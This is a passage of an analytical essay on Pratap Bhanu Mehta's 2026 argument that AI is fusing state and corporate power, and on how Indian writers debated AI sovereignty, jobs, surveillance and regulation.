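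The government has also put pressure on companies that cooperate with it. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer law. The agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Reprisal might explain the subpoena to Anthropic, but not easily the one to OpenAI, which was supplying the Pentagon at the time. So far, the alliance does not seem to have ended ordinary regulation. However, a subpoena is only a demand for information, and the investigation could end without a penalty.

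### What follows for democracy

Mehta does not expect voters to gain from the decline of exit, because he thinks governments would rather have large firms' help than use the chance to tax and regulate them more firmly. He sees "a re-embedding of capital in the state", which leaves society out. Many people had hoped instead that a retreat from globalisation would bring markets back under society's control.

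If he is right, a change of government might not alter much, because the next government would want the same data centres and defence suppliers. Citizens would face a powerful state and powerful firms with little reason to check each other. This argument connects to his older work on why elections fail to make a state answerable. Mehta warns that greater concentration could also bring financial instability and then a deeper backlash. He doubts that presenting technology as the saviour of a national civilisation can give people the sense of meaning that populists supposedly wanted.

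Mehta qualifies this argument in several ways. Besides conceding that he overstates how coherent the change is, he allows that older institutions and markets will continue, that labour still matters and that countries still depend on one another. He says time will show which explanation of the backlash lasts, though he prefers the view that it was "less a populist revolt from below than a technology-driven realignment from above". Yet in his last sentence he asks readers to remember the transformation that AI "has already brought about", as if the matter were settled. The evidence from 2026 fits his earlier, more cautious claims much better than that sentence.

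Mehta proposes no remedy. Three days after his column, the security technologist Bruce Schneier posted *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay written with Nathan Sanders (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). They also warn that people are using AI to concentrate power, and they point to democracies that are resisting with antitrust rules, protections for human rights and public alternatives to corporate AI. Mehta could fairly object that each of these relies on the state to restrain firms it has come to need, though he doesn't make this argument himself. The American ballot measures, however, suggest that local voters can sometimes act when a national government will not.

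All the harms Mehta describes come from people who remain in charge of AI. He does not discuss AI systems escaping human control, a danger many AI safety researchers focus on. Making AI systems reliably obedient would not prevent the harms he describes, and might make the systems more useful to the alliance of states and large firms he fears.

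## India's choices and the Indian debate on AI since February 2026

Mehta discusses India in one paragraph of his February column. He writes that the issue for India and much of Europe is whether a country's own companies and its government can together work on a large enough scale to compete. He thinks this now matters more than the usual policy questions of how strictly to regulate and how far to open the market.

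### The price of competing

This is awkward for India, because the partnership that might make it competitive is the one Mehta associates with surveillance and concentrated power. If the government picked two conglomerates to build Indian AI, gave them land and cheap electricity, and let them train models on health and tax records, India might get good models. It would also have two companies that no later government could risk offending, and ministries that knew far more about everyone's private life.

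Staying out of the race also has drawbacks. India would rent its AI from American or Chinese companies, and those companies' governments have some influence over them. The Indian state could also still surveil its citizens, since governments can buy surveillance tools abroad, as the Pegasus reports suggested.

Mehta presents competition as a challenge India faces, then warns that techno-nationalism may make inequalities of power worse, without choosing between these concerns. He probably means that India faces a dilemma, but an official could easily read the paragraph as advice to build national champions. He also never asks whether India has to compete at all, which is surprising because in his 2012 essay on inequality he was suspicious of people who defend an arrangement by calling it necessary.

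India could also end up with the surveillance but without the competitiveness. Linking databases is much easier than making advanced chips. The government has already enrolled almost every adult in Aadhaar, while India does not yet have frontier AI, as Ajay Kumar notes in *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026).

### The summit and the government's case

Mehta's column came out just after India hosted the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting in New Delhi, though he does not mention the summit. The organisers had scheduled it for 16 to 20 February at Bharat Mandapam, a vast convention centre. The day before it opened, Santwana Bhattacharya (2026) joked in *ChatGPT and the Republic of Noddies* that nobody fills that building to discuss potholes or the price of tomatoes.

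Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the summit that AI was a turning point in history and asked how to make it "human-centric", according to Ram Madhav's *As machines learn to think* (2026). The government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), reported that companies were investing about $70 billion in AI data centres in India and had announced another $90 billion. In the 2026–27 budget, the government proposed to exempt cloud companies from tax until 2047, the year by which it wants India to be a developed country.

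These figures partly support Mehta, since they show the government and large investors working more closely on physical infrastructure. But two decades of tax relief suggest that companies can still get better terms from India by threatening to build elsewhere. The investment also does not show that India's own firms are catching up, because foreign companies can own data centres in India.

Mehta had complained that techno-nationalists present technology as the saviour of a national civilisation. An official booklet for Mann ki Baat (2026), Modi's monthly radio programme, comes close to this. It traces India's vision for AI to the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, and to "a timeless civilisational truth" that knowledge is a shared inheritance and that power needs restraint. Mehta would hardly dispute either idea, but he would object to a government that praised restraint and then escaped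 it in practice.

The government's critics were not the only people concerned about concentrated power. At a summit session on AI and democracy on 20 February, Chinmay Pandya listed the concentration of power among AI's dangers, along with misinformation and polarisation, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Democracy* (2026). Martin Chungong, who heads the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global organisation of parliaments, told the same session that the conversation about AI could not be left to a few capitals and company boardrooms (*Democracy Cannot Be Automated*, 2026). Mehta is more worried about what governments and companies will agree to than about how many people join the conversation.

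A narrower view of AI and democracy had appeared in The Indian Express on 17 February. *Can AI become democracy's ally, not its adversary?*, by the former chief election commissioner S. Y. Quraishi (2026), considered how AI might affect elections. Quraishi worried about deepfakes (convincing fake recordings) of politicians, but he also saw a use for AI in checking electoral rolls, to which officials make about 80 million additions, deletions and corrections a year. Accurate rolls and authentic videos would be worth having, but Mehta's older work explains why they would not be enough. Voters can choose a government freely and still have little control over what it does with their data.

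### What Mehta wrote next

The aggregator QOSHE lists no column by Mehta with AI in its title between 21 February and mid-April 2026, though he may have returned to the subject after that. His most closely related column from those weeks, *Revisiting 'The Wealth of Nations' and its abiding suspicion of concentrated power* (2026), appeared on 9 March, exactly 250 years after Adam Smith's book. It does not mention AI, but it bears on India's choice.

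Smith attacked mercantilism, the policy of restricting trade for the supposed good of the nation. Mehta reads the attack as an explanation of how private interests capture states. He writes that protectionism appeals to national pride but entrenches monopolies at consumers' expense. In Mehta's view, Smith valued free trade as a way to restrain concentrated economic power.

Mehta does not apply this to AI, but doing so is fairly easy. If India kept out foreign models to help a domestic company, Indian schools and clinics might pay more for worse software, and the company would have less reason to improve it.

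The March column also makes the February one harder to interpret. In February Mehta thought capital was being absorbed into the state, while the March column, on Smith, is about owners of capital bending the state to their purposes. Stronger and more independent ministries would help if companies have captured the government, but they could make things worse if the government is directing the companies. Both may be happening at once, in which case India would need ministries that can resist pressure from companies and courts that can check those ministries.

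His other appearances that spring and summer were mainly about democracy. On 1 April he wrote about the war in Iran in *Democracy has already lost the war* (2026) and compared the media of most democracies to the propaganda machinery of authoritarian states. Two days later he recorded an interview for the podcast Ideas of India (2026), which released it on 21 May. The interview's published outline includes segments on sincerity in a digital age and on how concentrated power distorts the state, but does not list AI as a topic. On 19 June he led a discussion at Heidelberg University on the state of India's democracy, according to the South Asia Institute's *Guest Talk by Pratap Bhanu Mehta on 19.06.2026* (2026). He called the current moment in Indian politics unprecedented.

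Other writers on AI in India had different worries, and there is no sign that any of them was answering Mehta. Ram Madhav and P. Chidambaram published within a day of him and do not mention his column. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders first published their essay in The Times of India on 18 February, before Mehta's column appeared. Comparing these writers with Mehta helps show what is distinctive in his argument, but it is not evidence of his influence.

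### Dependence on foreign AI

Many Indian writers shared Mehta's concern about India's position but worried more about foreign power than about an alliance at home. A 29 April essay in The India Forum (2026) warned that the American technology giants have unprecedented market power and the backing of the Trump administration. It argued that India should therefore work with them but protect its freedom to make its own policy. For India, the alliance Mehta describes is already a foreign one, between these companies and the US government, and Indians cannot vote either of them out.

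Harishankar Vyas (2026) put it more bluntly in the Hindi press in October, asking in his headline, *दुनिया बना रही बुद्धि, भारत बनेगा पालतू?*, whether India would become a pet while the world built intelligence.

Nitin Desai, an economist and former United Nations official, proposed that India build more of its AI at home. In *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (Business Standard, 2026), he reports that a Chinese model refused to answer his question about the events at Tiananmen in 1989. Another Chinese model gave balanced answers in English and slanted ones in Chinese. He adds that quite a few American and French models also seem to reflect their governments' outlook. Desai therefore wants India to promote domestic models that are relatively free of control by owners and the government. He also wants India to stop relying on foreign computing power, since by his figures the country generates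 20 per cent of the world's data but holds only 3 per cent.

This would escape Mehta's dilemma if it worked. But those who can pay for a frontier model are mostly large owners and governments, and they will expect something in return. A publicly funded model under an independent board might stay independent, as some public broadcasters do. It would probably trail the best American models, and Desai accepts that the real test is whether Indians would use it. Falling prices would at least make it easier for a smaller organisation to keep up.

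In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, Urvashi Aneja (2026) argues that India does not have to build its own models. She observes that nearly all of India's many specialised models run on top of models from a handful of American labs. She objects to this dependence only where India cannot negotiate the terms. She proposes independent testing, backed by the government's power as one of the largest buyers of AI.

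For instance, a state government might want a chatbot to answer farmers' questions about crop insurance. Before paying, it could require the seller to show that the chatbot understands Bhojpuri and gives correct answers about local policies. It could keep checking after the launch and switch suppliers if the answers got worse.

Aneja admits that good tests are scarce. She cites a review of 445 tests of language models in which only 16 per cent used rigorous methods to compare models. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without defining it. Many Indian languages have no test data, and questions translated from English don't reflect how people talk.

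Even so, hers is the best practical reply to Mehta's question about India, because it needs neither a national champion nor a data centre to rival the largest American ones. The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic showed how much pressure a large customer can apply when it has other suppliers. But it also showed that a buyer can apply that pressure for whatever purpose it chooses, and an interior ministry could use it to demand better tools for identifying protesters. The testers would need to be independent of both the ministry and the seller, and Indian governments have not always welcomed such independence.

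### Jobs and small firms

Mehta says only that AI's effects on jobs are "much discussed". P. Chidambaram, an opposition politician and former finance minister, considers them the main problem. In *Aye for AI, but some fear too* (2026), published in The Indian Express on 22 February, he points to a youth unemployment rate of 15 per cent. About 55 per cent of working Indians are self-employed or in casual labour. India's largest software services company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced in 2025 that it would lay off more than 12,000 employees. He thinks the situation will become explosive if educated young people cannot find work either.

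Much of his answer concerns education. He wants schools to separate academic from vocational students in the later years. He wants colleges to close weak general degree courses and move students towards science or practical skills. He also wants local banks to support local markets, and help for small firms, which he calls India's biggest job creators.

Chidambaram, like Mehta, dislikes big business, but mainly because he thinks small firms hire people. Mehta's concern is that large firms help governments control people. If Mehta is right that competing requires scale, a country of small firms will not build frontier AI. It might still do well by using other people's models, which is closer to Aneja's position.

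Chidambaram's boldest proposal is to require any company that destroys jobs with AI to create an equal number. This would be hard to enforce in the software industry, where an American bank can hire a cheaper firm in another country. A factory that supplies the local market could less easily avoid the rule. In software services, then, the ability of clients to take their business abroad still limits what an Indian government can demand, whatever is happening to data centres.

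Job losses also matter more to Mehta's own argument than he allows. Workers who can stop work have some power over companies and governments, and they lose that power if software can replace them.

### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

Ram Madhav, a former general secretary of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, wrote in The Indian Express on the same day as Mehta. Madhav mainly complains that AI has not received the kind of serious moral thought that followed earlier upheavals. He writes that industrialisation prompted Marx's work and nuclear weapons led to a treaty, while the first big philosophical response to AI came from the Vatican in 2020.

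Madhav also calls AI "very democratic in nature", because any skilled group can build with it. Mehta, in the same newspaper, says AI takes enormous capital. Each is right about part of the industry. A few students can build a useful app in a week, but it will probably run on a model that only a very rich company could train, and that company can raise the price or cut off their access.

Madhav quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether it can be controlled at all. Mehta writes only about who controls it. By autumn 2026, more Indian writers were asking whether AI could be controlled, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

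Kumar's Business Standard column appeared on the eve of Gandhi's birthday, and its title uses the word for Gandhi's principle of non-violence. Kumar takes up both halves of Hawking's remark, fearing both superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and its concentration in the United States and China. He suggests that India write rules that tighten as a model becomes more capable, much as laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. An authority with delegated powers could act quickly when a new risk appeared. India could also bring together countries outside the two leading powers to share information and press for common safeguards.

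Kumar treats concentration mainly as a problem between countries, so he would count a bigger role for India as progress. Mehta would probably ask what Indian citizens gain from their government having more say over AI if they have no more control over the government itself. A regulator with emergency powers would also need a court willing to review its decisions promptly, and the long delay over Aadhaar gives reason to doubt that it would have one. But Kumar addresses the danger of AI escaping human control, which Mehta leaves out. If that happens, it will matter much less which people had been in charge.

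Some people dismissed the warnings because AI companies were making them too. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, reply that AI may be deadly even if the companies' bosses are trying to fool the public. A person's motive for giving a warning does not make the warning false. The same caution applies to Mehta's argument, because regulation that a company welcomes for keeping out smaller rivals may still protect people.

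### Capital, before and after Mehta's column

The novelist Arundhati Roy is much less patient with the companies. In *Apocalypse Now and Then* (2026), she describes AI as the final destination of capitalism. She suspects that talk of extinction makes the companies look powerful and will raise their value when they go public. She notes that their leaders hurried to engage with Coxon but had not supported earlier critics. Meredith Whittaker left Google in 2019 after objecting to its work on American military drones, and Timnit Gebru lost her job there in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper on the harms of language models.

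Roy thinks the AI and weapons industries have since merged their interests, which is close to Mehta's view of large firms and the state. She also names people and particular contracts, which are missing from his column. Her explanation of the extinction warnings is weaker, because Coxon had left the company and a warning that a product might kill everyone also gives governments a strong reason to restrict it.

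Schneier and Sanders show how AI companies could gain power without allying with the state. They describe arms races in which each side uses more AI because the other does, and the companies selling it get paid whichever side wins. In 2017, when an American regulator asked for public comments on internet rules, broadband companies arranged for millions of fraudulent comments, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions on the other side. With today's AI, both sides can write better comments, and officials need AI to read them.

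This explains the growing concentration of power without assuming, as Mehta does, that someone wants social control. It also lets citizens respond by using the same tools. Schneier and Sanders's other remedies, antitrust law and public AI, would suit India better than a national champion, provided the public AI did not become another instrument of the government.

The India Forum's review essay *Artificial Intelligence and its Discontents-II* connected AI with both state surveillance and corporate power in August 2021, four and a half years before Mehta's column did. It described AI as a tool of both, and noted how much money and computing power AI needed. It also discussed Aadhaar, the Indian example that Mehta leaves out, calling it a collaboration between state and market, which wanted data for different purposes.

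Mehta adds that companies now have a reason to give up the open global economy that had served them so well, because their most valuable assets can no longer move. He also connects this to the backlash against globalisation, which the 2021 essay does not try to explain. But he leaves out much of what that essay covered, including the low-paid workers who label data and the mines that supply minerals.

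The older essay also makes his argument harder to apply to India. It compares Aadhaar to the Bombay Plan of 1944, in which leading Indian industrialists accepted government intervention because only the state could build the infrastructure they needed. Indian capital therefore relied on the state long before AI. The "re-embedding" that Mehta sees in the United States may be a change there, but in India it looks more like the same reliance extended to a new technology.
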